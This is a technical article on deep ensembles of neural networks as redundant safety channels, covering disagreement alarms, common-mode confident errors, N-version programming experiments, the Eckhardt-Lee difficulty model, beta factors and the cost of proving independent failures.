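# Deep ensembles as redundant channels and the confident errors their members share

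## Deep ensembles, redundant channels and the errors no alarm catches

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that are trained separately on the same task. Engineers usually change only the random starting weights and the order of the data between training runs. They then run every member on each input and combine the outputs, which tends to give a more accurate answer than a single network would. Disagreement between members also provides a warning. Members that give different answers to the same input cannot all be right, so a system can respond by slowing down, stopping or passing the case to a person. Aircraft and chemical plants use duplicated sensors in much the same way.

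When every member of an ensemble gives the same wrong answer with high confidence, the outputs look just like those of an ensemble that is right, so no rule based only on the outputs can tell the two cases apart. How far a safety analysis may rely on the alarm depends on how often this happens.

### From one classifier to an ensemble

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input, its last layer produces one non-negative number per class, and the numbers sum to one, so people read them as probabilities. The class with the largest number is the predicted label, and that number is the confidence. Suppose a classifier sorts speed-limit signs from a car's camera into three classes, 30, 50 and 80. An output of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) means the predicted label is 30, with confidence 0.8.

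A speed-limit classifier built this way has no "none of these" option, so it still labels a parking sign as 30, 50 or 80. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, approach classifiers from functional safety and treat the missing "don't know" as the basic difficulty. A confidence threshold is a partial substitute, since the system can reject any answer below, say, 0.9. But it catches only wrong answers with low confidence, and neural networks are prone to confident mistakes.

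The standard recipe for a deep ensemble goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, a DeepMind paper that appeared at the NIPS conference in 2017. Its authors wanted uncertainty estimates without the labour of Bayesian neural networks, which learn a whole distribution over weights. The builder picks a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network minimises its expected loss by outputting the true probabilities (the ordinary cross-entropy loss qualifies). The builder then starts *M* copies of the network from different random weights, with *M* = 5 as the default, and trains each copy on the full training set in its own random order. At run time the ensemble's output is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

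$$\bar p(y|x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y|x)$$

The recipe also included adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples, slightly perturbed to raise the loss, but the paper marked it as optional. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) left it out in *Deep Ensembles*. Giving each member a different random resample of the data, the older way of making an ensemble diverse, worsened results in the 2016 experiments. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

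Little has changed since. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) build their ensembles the same way for networks that stand in for airflow and crash simulations. So the members of a typical ensemble still share an architecture, a training set and every labelling mistake in it, and differ only by chance.

### Three measures of disagreement

Fort and colleagues measure disagreement between two networks as the share of test inputs on which their labels differ. An alarm needs a figure for a single input, and the natural counterpart is the share of member pairs whose labels differ on that input:

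$$D_{\text{label}}(x) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\,[\,f_i(x)\neq f_j(x)\,]$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is member *i*'s label, and the bracket counts 1 when the labels differ and 0 otherwise. The variance works on probabilities instead. With $\ell$ for the label that the averaged output favours, it is

$$D_{\text{var}}(x) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m}\big(p_m(\ell|x)-\bar p(\ell|x)\big)^2$$

The same formula serves networks that predict a quantity, such as a pressure, with the predicted values in place of the probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes in all classes at once. It is the entropy of the averaged output minus the average entropy of the members' outputs:

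$$D_{\text{JS}}(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k}p_k\ln p_k$$

Entropy is high for a spread-out output and zero for a certain one, so the divergence is large when members are individually sure of different things. (Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the same quantity multiplied by *M*.)

Now let five members look at four signs, each of which really shows 30. The numbers are invented for the illustration.

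| Sign | Members' outputs for (30, 50, 80) | Average | Label | Variance | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) twice; (0.6, 0.3, 0.1); (0.2, 0.7, 0.1); (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| In glare | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) twice; (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) three times | (0.05, 0.39, 0.56) | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| In fog | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) five times | (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
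| With a sticker | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) twice; (0.02, 0.97, 0.01); (0.03, 0.96, 0.01) twice | (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

For the worn sign, three members answer 30 and two answer 50, so 3 × 2 = 6 of the 10 pairs differ. The five probabilities for 30 differ from their mean of 0.5 by 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.4. The squares of these differences sum to 0.44, and dividing by four gives a sample variance of 0.11. The averaged output has an entropy of 0.943 and the members' average entropy is 0.723, a difference of 0.22.

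The label measure gives the worn sign and the sign in glare the same score, although the members are far surer of their conflicting answers in the glare. The graded measures give the two signs different scores. Which measure works best has to be tested. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared a small language model with a lower-precision copy of itself, and found that a change of label and the Jensen-Shannon divergence both predicted wrong answers less well than a simpler score, which measures how little probability the second copy gave to the first copy's answer. A change of label ignores how strongly the copies disagree, and the divergence also counts differences over options that neither copy chose.

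None of this helps with the sign with the sticker, because all three measures compare members with one another and never with the truth. Tangsali and colleagues note that, in their simulators, members that converge to highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even where their shared prediction is inaccurate. In a regression example from the 2016 paper, five networks trained in the usual way, on squared error, predicted the release years of songs. The 80% intervals drawn from the spread of the five predictions contained only about 20% of the true values.

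### Voting and comparison

In safety engineering, a channel is one of several components that can each perform or check the same function. Having more than one channel is called redundancy, and it serves two purposes that machine-learning researchers often treat as one.

Redundant channels can mask an error by voting or detect it by comparison. In voting, three channels each compute a value and the system acts on the majority, so a single faulty channel never affects the outcome. In comparison, two channels each compute a value. If the values differ, the system cannot determine which is right, so it goes to a safe state or calls for help. Nelson's review of fault-tolerant hardware lists error detection and fault masking as separate mechanisms. Doran and Reif describe voting as masking, but the "voter" in their main experiment returns "Undecided" when two networks differ, which is comparison.

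Doran and Reif tested two ways of combining a pair of small convolutional networks for handwritten digits, both trained on the same 60,000 images. One network stores each activation (a neuron's output) in one bit and the other in two. On 10,000 test images, the one-bit network made 42 errors and the two-bit network made 49. When Doran and Reif added the two networks' outputs and took the highest total, a form of voting, 37 wrong answers remained, all unmarked. When they compared the networks' labels instead, the system withheld an answer on 46 images, and 21 wrong answers passed unmarked.

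A deep ensemble uses the same outputs to vote, by averaging them, and to compare its members, by scoring their disagreement. The vote goes wrong when enough members make the same error to decide the result, whereas the comparison misses an error only when all of them make it. The well-documented accuracy gain from averaging is therefore weak evidence about how well the disagreement score catches errors. Averaging could improve accuracy a lot by cancelling members' scattered errors and still leave the errors that every member makes.

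Duplicating a network would not help either. Doran and Reif presented one image to the same network 10,000 times and got the same output each time. Comparing two identical copies can therefore reveal a hardware fault, such as a bit flipped by radiation, but not a wrong classification. Any protection an ensemble gives against wrong classifications has to come from differences between its members.

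### Where the alarm enters a hazard analysis

Engineers record judgements of this kind in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet that lists each component's failure modes, the different ways its output can depart from correct service. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues use the term in this sense in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* and rank the modes by severity. For each mode, the analyst records the effect on the whole system and rates how severe the effect is, how often the mode occurs, and how likely it is to be detected before it does harm. For the sign reader, one failure mode is "reports a higher limit than the sign shows", and the effect is a car doing 50 in a 30 zone. Test data give a first estimate of how often this occurs. Ensemble disagreement counts towards the detection rating, and how much it should count depends on its detection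 coverage, the fraction of dangerous errors that the alarm flags. Functional-safety standards set bands for this coverage.

Coverage comes straight out of a two-by-two table. Here is one for Doran and Reif's digit readers, worked out from their published percentages, with the one-bit network as the one that acts and the two-bit network as its checker:

| | One-bit network right | One-bit network wrong |
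|---|---|---|
| Networks agree | 9,933 | 21 |
| Networks disagree | 25 | 21 |

Agreement on a right answer is normal operation, and disagreement over a right answer is a false alarm, which only reduces availability. Disagreement over a wrong answer is a detected error. Agreement on a wrong answer lets the error reach the rest of the system undetected. This happened with 21 of the 42 errors, so coverage is 50%. If the two networks had erred independently at their measured rates, both would have been wrong on about 0.2 images in 10,000.

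These are small numbers from an easy task, and a count of 21 out of 42 is compatible with a true coverage of about a third to two thirds. Another pair in the same study, two fully connected networks that again differed only in activation bits, had a lower coverage of 30%. They gave the same wrong digit for 112 of the 160 images that the one-bit version got wrong.

### All wrong, and all wrong alike

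Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, has two terms for channels that fail together. *Common cause failures* (2015) are failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. *Common mode failures* (2024) are failures of several items in the same way, possibly from different causes. Only the mode matters for an alarm that compares outputs. If five members misread the stickered sign in the same way, the comparator receives the same five outputs whether the errors have one cause or five.

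A common-mode confident error is an input on which all members give the same wrong label, each with high confidence. Of the four signs, only the one with the sticker qualifies. In the glare all five members are wrong, but they split between 50 and 80, so the disagreement alarm goes off. In the fog they all give the same wrong label, but their confidence of 0.4 falls below any sensible threshold, so the confidence alarm goes off. An input that every member gets wrong escapes both alarms only if the members also agree on the label and are confident in it, so counting all the inputs that every member gets wrong gives an upper bound on the errors that slip through.

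With five members, a single threshold on the averaged confidence can replace both alarms. If any member's top label differs from the ensemble's, that member gives the ensemble's label a probability of at most 0.5, so the average cannot exceed (4 × 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9. An averaged confidence above 0.9 therefore guarantees that all five members have the same top label, but that label can still be wrong.

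How loose the upper bound is depends on the task. Doran and Reif's two digit readers were both wrong on 24 images, and on 21 of them they gave the same wrong digit, so there the bound is tight. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, counted the two outcomes separately for pairs of 22-layer networks that started from different random seeds and learned from half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both networks gave the same wrong label in 10.5% of comparisons and different wrong labels in 8.1%. So when two networks both erred, they erred alike 56% of the time. (The paper's printed formula for the second figure would also half-count pairs with one right member. Its worked example does not, and the example's reading fits better: under the formula the average member would err on 18.6% of images,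 less often than the ensemble at about 22%.)

Counting pairs of members that agree on a wrong answer overstates the problem of undetected errors in a larger ensemble. In that worked example, five members answer 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8, and the correct answer is 7. The two 6s count as a wrong agreement and so do the two 8s, but comparing all five answers would raise the alarm.

The confidence condition can be tested on language models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) put graduate-level science questions to models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of the 46 questions they shared, and they picked the same wrong option on 10 of those 15 (67%), where a shuffled baseline predicts about 31%. Averaged across the Claude models in the comparison, confidence on these shared errors was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. Fifteen questions is a very small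 sample, but a check for low confidence would not have flagged many of them.

Common-mode errors often have a visible cause. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then showed it letters, which were out-of-distribution (absent from the training data). Agreement was highest on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. In a case study in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four language models all answered 2,500 revolutions to a physics problem whose answer is 3,536. They had all set up the acceleration phase in the same way, whereas arithmetic slips would have led to different answers.

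When borrowing figures from reliability engineering, it matters whether members that are all wrong also give the same wrong answer. The beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures assumed to strike all channels at once, would count the glare and the sticker equally. The distinction disappears on a task with only two classes. A network that decides between tumour and no tumour can give only one wrong answer for each scan, so members that are all wrong must agree, and low confidence is the only warning left.

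## Reliability theory for channels that fail together

The usual case for redundancy rests on a multiplication. Suppose each of *n* channels fails on an input with probability *p*, and a failure in one channel makes failures in the others neither more nor less likely. Then the probability that all of them fail on the same input is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ fail}) = p^n$$

If channels failed independently, each with probability *p* = 0.01, two would fail together on one input in 10,000 and five on one in 10 billion, so enough mediocre channels would make a nearly perfect system. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, dismisses such results as "little more than mathematical curiosities", because real channels are rarely, and probably never, fully independent.

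Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is most plausible for parts that wear out, since two pumps have no obvious reason to seize up in the same hour. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a NASA-led project, hardware redundancy works well against physical wear, but redundant software helps only as far as design faults show up as independent failures. A neural network's wrong answer is like a design fault because the network gives it every time it receives that input, as Doran and Reif showed by presenting one image 10,000 times. The software engineers who tested the multiplication in the 1980s were therefore testing something close to a deep ensemble.

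### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without conferring. The system runs all the versions on each input, and a voter takes the majority output. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, date the method to the late 1970s. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

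By the mid-1980s the method was in use. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for long enough. In the Gothenburg area, the Swedish railways switched the signals to red when two programs disagreed. Both systems compared outputs, as an ensemble alarm does, rather than voting. Some engineers also proposed to save on testing by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treating an output as correct whenever the versions agreed. An ensemble's user makes the same inference when no alarm goes off. In both cases, the inference fails on inputs where the versions or members make the same mistake.

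Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, under instructions not to discuss it with one another. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the same tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

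Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

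Their published counts also give the joint failure rates of a typical pair and a typical trio:

| Per million inputs | If failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen program fails | 702 | 702 |
| Two randomly chosen programs both fail | 0.4 | 13 |
| At least two of three randomly chosen programs fail | 1.1 | 37 |

A pair of programs failed together over thirty times as often as independence predicts. Even so, when one program failed, a second program picked at random failed with it only about 1.8% of the time (13 of 702 failures), so comparing the two would have flagged at least 98% of the first program's failures.

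Some pairs were much worse than that average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. Comparing the two programs would have caught program 8's failures only when their wrong outputs differed. Program 7 failed on 71 inputs, and programs 12 and 14 both failed on every one of those. Littlewood concludes that even if we knew what redundancy achieves on average, the particular channels a builder ends up with could do much better or much worse, so claims about a particular safety-critical system should be conservative unless someone has measured it.

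Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. This shared mistake made two programs fail on the same input only eight times. Other programs failed together although their faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Knight and Leveson eventually traced these coincidences to certain inputs that made the programs fail even though the programs worked in different ways. In a questionnaire, the students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as hard.

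### The objections

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and from his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections one by one and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avižienis blamed the coincident failures on a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' own experiments, though they conceded that the inputs in that experiment may have been chosen to be hard. The critics also thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few, but the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 tests only screened entries for the experiment. The critics' last objection was that a six-page specification was too small for programmers to differ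 much, and they cited their own 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document was long because it prescribed algorithms, which gives programmers less freedom.

The most substantial claim was that a later experiment at UCLA had produced a different result, with only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. But that is a count of faults, and two programs can share a fault without failing together, or fail together because of different faults. The UCLA team had published no test of whether failures coincided more often than they would by chance. Another group, which included one of the critics, ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities in the NASA project and also rejected independence.

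Mark Joseph, a former student of Avižienis, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its versions failed, even if the wrong outputs all differed. They answered that a system that produces no answer has also failed. They were right about systems that vote, but Joseph's objection deserves more credit than it received because it holds for systems that compare outputs. If two railway programs fail in different ways, the signals turn red, as the designers intended. The distinction did not affect Knight and Leveson's own voting figures, because they repeated the vote element by element and got identical results.

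Knight and Leveson rejected independence for only one problem, a narrower claim than their critics supposed, and said that N-version programming might still reach a required reliability with more versions. The software engineer Les Hatton later argued that developers who can afford several versions should build them, since a voting system is likely to beat a single program even when failures are correlated. The table above supports him: a two-out-of-three vote would have failed about 19 times less often than a single program, although independence predicts a factor of more than 600. His argument depends on the advantage of voting continuing to grow as the individual programs improve, though more slowly than independence predicts, and other published data suggest that the advantage may not keep growing.

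### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985, the year before the full account of the experiment appeared. In their model, as Littlewood sets it out, the difficulty function $\theta(x)$ is the fraction that fail on input *x*, out of all the programs that competent teams could write for a given specification. Once written, a program is deterministic, so it either always fails on *x* or never does. The probability of failure comes from not knowing in advance which program a team will write.

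Averaging the difficulty over all the inputs the system will meet gives the failure probability of a single randomly produced program, $p = E[\theta]$. Now let two teams work separately. On a particular input *x* they fail independently, each with probability $\theta(x)$, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging that over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2]$$

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so $\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = E[\theta^2] - p^2$, and therefore

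$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

A variance cannot be negative. Two programs produced this way can never do better, on average, than independence, and they match it only if every input is equally difficult. Here are three imaginary tasks on which a single program always fails 1% of the time:

| Difficulty | Var(θ) | Both programs fail | Chance that the second fails, given that the first has |
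|---|---|---|---|
| Every input has θ = 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| A tenth of the inputs have θ = 0.1, the rest 0 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 10% |
| One per cent of the inputs have θ = 1, the rest 0 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 100% |

One program fails equally often on each of these tasks. A second program is an excellent check when all inputs are equally difficult, but worthless when every program fails on the same 1% of inputs. As the last column shows, a failure by the first program is evidence that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the second fails too. In Littlewood's example of an aircraft flown by computer, landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in calm air, whichever team does the programming.

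Littlewood credits the model with separating independent work from independent failure, since people in this field used to say that the first would produce the second. The teams work independently, and on any one input their failures are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, and over the whole run of inputs the failures are dependent.

The model describes a deep ensemble more exactly than it describes programming teams. Treating real teams as independent draws is an idealisation, because they share textbooks and talk to mathematicians. Once the architecture and training data are fixed, the members of a standard ensemble are independent draws, because each is trained from its own random seed. For a network, $\theta(x)$ is the share of seeds that lead to a wrong answer on *x*. It already includes the effects of everything the members have in common, such as a mislabelled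 or missing kind of training example.

For *n* members, the same argument gives $E[\theta^n]$ as the probability that all of them fail. As *n* grows, the contribution from inputs with $\theta$ below 1 shrinks toward zero, leaving the share of inputs on which every seed fails. In the task with a hard tenth, five members all fail on one input in a million. In the task where every seed fails on 1% of the inputs, all members fail together on one input in a hundred, whether there are five or five hundred of them.

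Littlewood thought the Eckhardt-Lee model would stay largely conceptual for software, because estimating $\theta$ takes many versions and real projects can afford only two or three. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs allow a rough estimate. On their task $E[\theta^2]$ was about 26 times $p^2$, so difficulty was very uneven across inputs. Networks, at least small ones, are far cheaper to produce in quantity, so anyone with labelled test data can train a few dozen and count how many fail on each input, although labelling the data remains the expensive part.

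### Building channels that differ on purpose

Since identical recipes can do no better than independence, the obvious remedy is to use different ones. Baudry and Monperrus pass on a distinction between random diversity, which arises when teams work separately and happen to differ, and enforced diversity, where someone deliberately requires different algorithms or data structures. Littlewood and Miller extended the Eckhardt-Lee model to enforced diversity in 1989. Let one team use method A and another method B, which may differ in programming language or testing procedure. Each method has its own difficulty function. On a particular input both programs fail with probability $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$, and averaging over the inputs gives

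$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the pair then fails together less often than independent channels would. In the task where a tenth of the inputs have $\theta$ = 0.1, suppose that method B also has a hard tenth. If the two hard tenths are the same inputs, the joint failure probability is still 0.001. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, as expected by chance, it is 0.0001, the same as for independent channels. If the hard inputs do not overlap, the programs never fail together.

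Littlewood also shows that a mixed pair is the best choice when a builder knows that methods A and B differ, but has no reason to think that a pair made by A would fail more or less often than a pair made by B. The gain may be modest. Using hypothetical data on a four-component system from an earlier paper by R. P. Hughes, Littlewood supposes that two components are of type A and two of type B. The estimated probability of failing together is 0.091 for the two type A components, 0.076 for the two type B components, and 0.066 for a mixed pair, compared with 0.029 if failures were independent. Littlewood suspects that negative covariance is very rare in practice.

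Changing only the random seed leaves an ensemble in the Eckhardt-Lee case, where the probability that two members fail together is at least $p^2$. It can fall below $p^2$ only if the members differ in something that changes which inputs are hard, such as their architecture, their training data or the sensor that feeds them. Such a difference makes a lower probability possible but does not guarantee it.

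### The beta factor

Engineers who assess hardware rarely try to estimate a difficulty function. They use a single number. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model for the nuclear industry in the mid-1970s. It splits a channel's failure rate $\lambda$ into an independent part and a part that strikes every channel at once:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda$$

The beta factor is thus also the probability that a given failure of one channel takes the others with it. For two channels that each fail on an input with probability *p*, the joint failure probability is

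$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2p^2$$

The common-cause term is proportional to *p* and the independent term to *p*², so when *p* is small the common-cause term usually makes up most of the total. With *p* = 0.01 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the common-cause term contributes 0.001 and the independent term 0.00008.

Estimates of beta for hardware mostly lie between about 1% and 10%. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, has assessors estimate beta from a checklist of 37 questions. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the result is between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. An older checklist gives values from 0.1% to 30%. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) says that common-cause failures typically make up a tenth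 of all failures. Data from the early 1980s that Littlewood cites show higher betas, between 7% and 40%. The same source considers a system that needs two of its three channels to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. If the channels were independent, each could fail 18 times in a thousand demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each could fail only five times.

Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2023), in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, found twenty variants of the model in use. They explain that the original works well for two channels but predicts a lower reliability than engineers observe for more, because it assumes that every common cause disables every channel. Beta may also rise as the channels improve. Littlewood points out that the work engineers do to make a single channel more reliable may find the faults peculiar to that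 channel and miss those it shares with the others. Hatton's argument for several versions would then fail at the high levels of channel reliability where builders of very reliable systems need it.

The standard's method for estimating beta is a poor fit for neural network ensembles because its checklist was designed for common failures of hardware and scores things like physical separation, maintenance procedures and environmental control. Two networks trained on the same mislabelled images could score very well because they run in separate cabinets, even though they may have learned the same errors. The fit is imperfect even for conventional systems. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, found from railway safety records that most common cause failures came from operations, whereas the standard concentrates on design, and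 that the standard's estimates are often too conservative. For networks, there is little reason to expect the estimates to err on the conservative side.

### Correlated errors

Anyone with two trained networks and a labelled test set can measure dependence directly. Write $F_1$ for a variable that is 1 when network 1 is wrong and 0 when it is right, and $F_2$ likewise for network 2. The average of the product $F_1F_2$ is the probability that both are wrong, and by the definition of covariance

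$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[F_1F_2] = E[F_1]\,E[F_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(F_1,F_2)$$

The Pearson correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If both networks have the same error rate *p*, the covariance is therefore $\rho\,p(1-p)$, and

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

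The approximation holds when *p* is small. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses this formula to assess networks for automated driving.

For small *p* the formula has the same form as the beta-factor model, with $\rho$ in place of $\beta$, and the two parameters mean nearly the same thing. Dividing the joint probability by *p* gives the chance that network 2 is wrong when network 1 is, which is $\rho + (1-\rho)p$, or about $\rho$. If *p* = 0.01 and $\rho$ = 0.6, for example, both networks are wrong on about 0.006 of inputs, sixty times the 0.0001 expected if their errors were independent. If we pessimistically assume that networks which are both wrong always agree, adding the second network cuts undetected errors by only about 40%. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations close to 0.6 even between networks with different architectures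 and training data.

Difficulty fits into the same formula. For members that come from one recipe, comparing it with Eckhardt and Lee's result gives

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

So the correlation measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. It is 0 when all inputs are equally hard, 0.09 in the task with the hard tenth, and 1 when all channels fail on exactly the same inputs. Knight and Leveson's programs had an average correlation of about 0.018, at the low end of the usual betas for hardware sensors. The correlation between Doran and Reif's two digit readers works out at 0.53.

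For more than two members, pairwise correlation does not determine how often all of them fail together. In the task with the hard tenth, *p* = 0.01, $\rho$ = 0.09 and five members all fail on one input in a million. Suppose that in another task every network fails on 0.092% of inputs, and every other input has $\theta$ = 0.0091. Each network again fails on 1% of inputs and each pair has a correlation of 0.09, but five members all fail on 0.092% of inputs, about 900 times as often. The beta-factor model corresponds to the second task, because it assumes that every common cause affects all the channels. An analyst who knows only the pairwise correlation cannot tell which of the two tasks the ensemble faces, or how much the third, fourth and fifth members reduce the rate of joint failure. Counting the inputs on which all five are wrong resolves this directly.

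### What it costs to prove independence

Redundancy appeals to makers of automated cars partly because it seems to make testing affordable. Gottschalk and colleagues start from Germany in 2019, where human drivers covered at least 250 million kilometres for each death they caused. They require an automated car to be ten to a hundred times safer and reserve part of the permitted risk for causes other than perception. On their most favourable assumptions, showing by direct testing that the perception system is good enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's yearly economic output.

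A system that fails each test with probability $p_{\text{tol}}$ passes *N* tests in a row with probability $(1-p_{\text{tol}})^N$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below $p_{\text{tol}}$, a tester needs this probability to be at most 0.05, which takes about $3/p_{\text{tol}}$ tests without a failure. For a tolerable rate of 0.0001, that is about 30,000 tests.

If two independent channels replace the system and a failure counts only when both are wrong, each channel needs a failure rate of only $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, or 0.01 in this example. Showing that takes about 370 failure-free tests per channel, at a slightly stricter confidence level so that the two claims hold jointly. In the driving case, the requirement falls from 1.5 trillion frames to about 52 million.

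The reduction in required data depends entirely on the correlation $\rho$. In the formula above, the independent term dominates only if $\rho$ is no larger than about *p*, which here is $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$. Gottschalk and colleagues show that the reduction quickly disappears at higher correlations. At $\rho$ = 0.01, which they describe as extremely weak, redundancy cuts the required data by a factor of at most 100, and the car again needs billions of frames.

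So the tester must show that $\rho$ is tiny, and that takes data too. Suppose the true correlation is exactly zero, the best possible case. An estimate of a correlation from *N* test inputs has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For the 95% confidence interval to lie within $\pm\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, the tester needs

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N}} \le \sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{3.84}{p_{\text{tol}}}$$

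For $p_{\text{tol}}$ = 0.0001 this is 38,400 tests, more than the 30,000 that testing the whole system directly would have taken. (The paper prints 2.706 where its own two-sided formula gives 3.84. With the smaller number the result is 27,000, and the conclusion is the same.)

The result follows from where evidence about dependence comes from. Inputs that both networks get right provide very little. Most of the evidence comes from checking whether network 2 also fails on the inputs that network 1 gets wrong. If network 2 is right on all *k* such inputs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it shares at most about 3/*k* of network 1's errors. Showing that this share is at most *p*, as independence requires, takes about 3/*p* errors. A network that errs with probability *p* needs about $3/p^2$ test inputs to produce them. Since $p^2$ is $p_{\text{tol}}$, the tester has to run enough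 inputs to make a joint failure likely if such failures occur at the rate $p_{\text{tol}}$.

Gottschalk and colleagues accept indirect arguments for independence instead of proof from scratch, such as that the sensors work on different physical principles, provided that someone carefully checks the assumptions. They also warn that a correlation measured in one place and season may not hold in another. A claim weaker than near-independence needs much less testing. To show that a second network shares no more than a tenth of the first one's errors, engineers need about 30 errors from the first network, none of them shared by the second. A network that is wrong on one input in a hundred makes that many errors in about 3,000 labelled tests. If the networks really share half their errors, the first few will already show that the claim is false.

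## What disagreement measures in theory

Checking whether networks share errors requires labelled test data, which is expensive. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so a system can do it on every input while it runs. How well disagreement works as an alarm depends on how closely it tracks the errors, and a few theoretical results describe that relation exactly.

### Two sources of uncertainty

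The entropy of the averaged output measures the ensemble's total uncertainty about an input. Rearranging the definition of the Jensen-Shannon divergence splits this total into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = D_{\text{JS}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p_m)$$

The total is the disagreement plus the members' average uncertainty. For the four speed-limit signs in the earlier example, the split looks like this (with three classes, the total cannot exceed about 1.10):

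| Sign | Total uncertainty | Disagreement | Members' average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| In glare | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| In fog | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |
| With a sticker | 0.154 | 0.002 | 0.152 |

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares cases like the fog to several doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and cases like the glare to doctors who make contradictory diagnoses.

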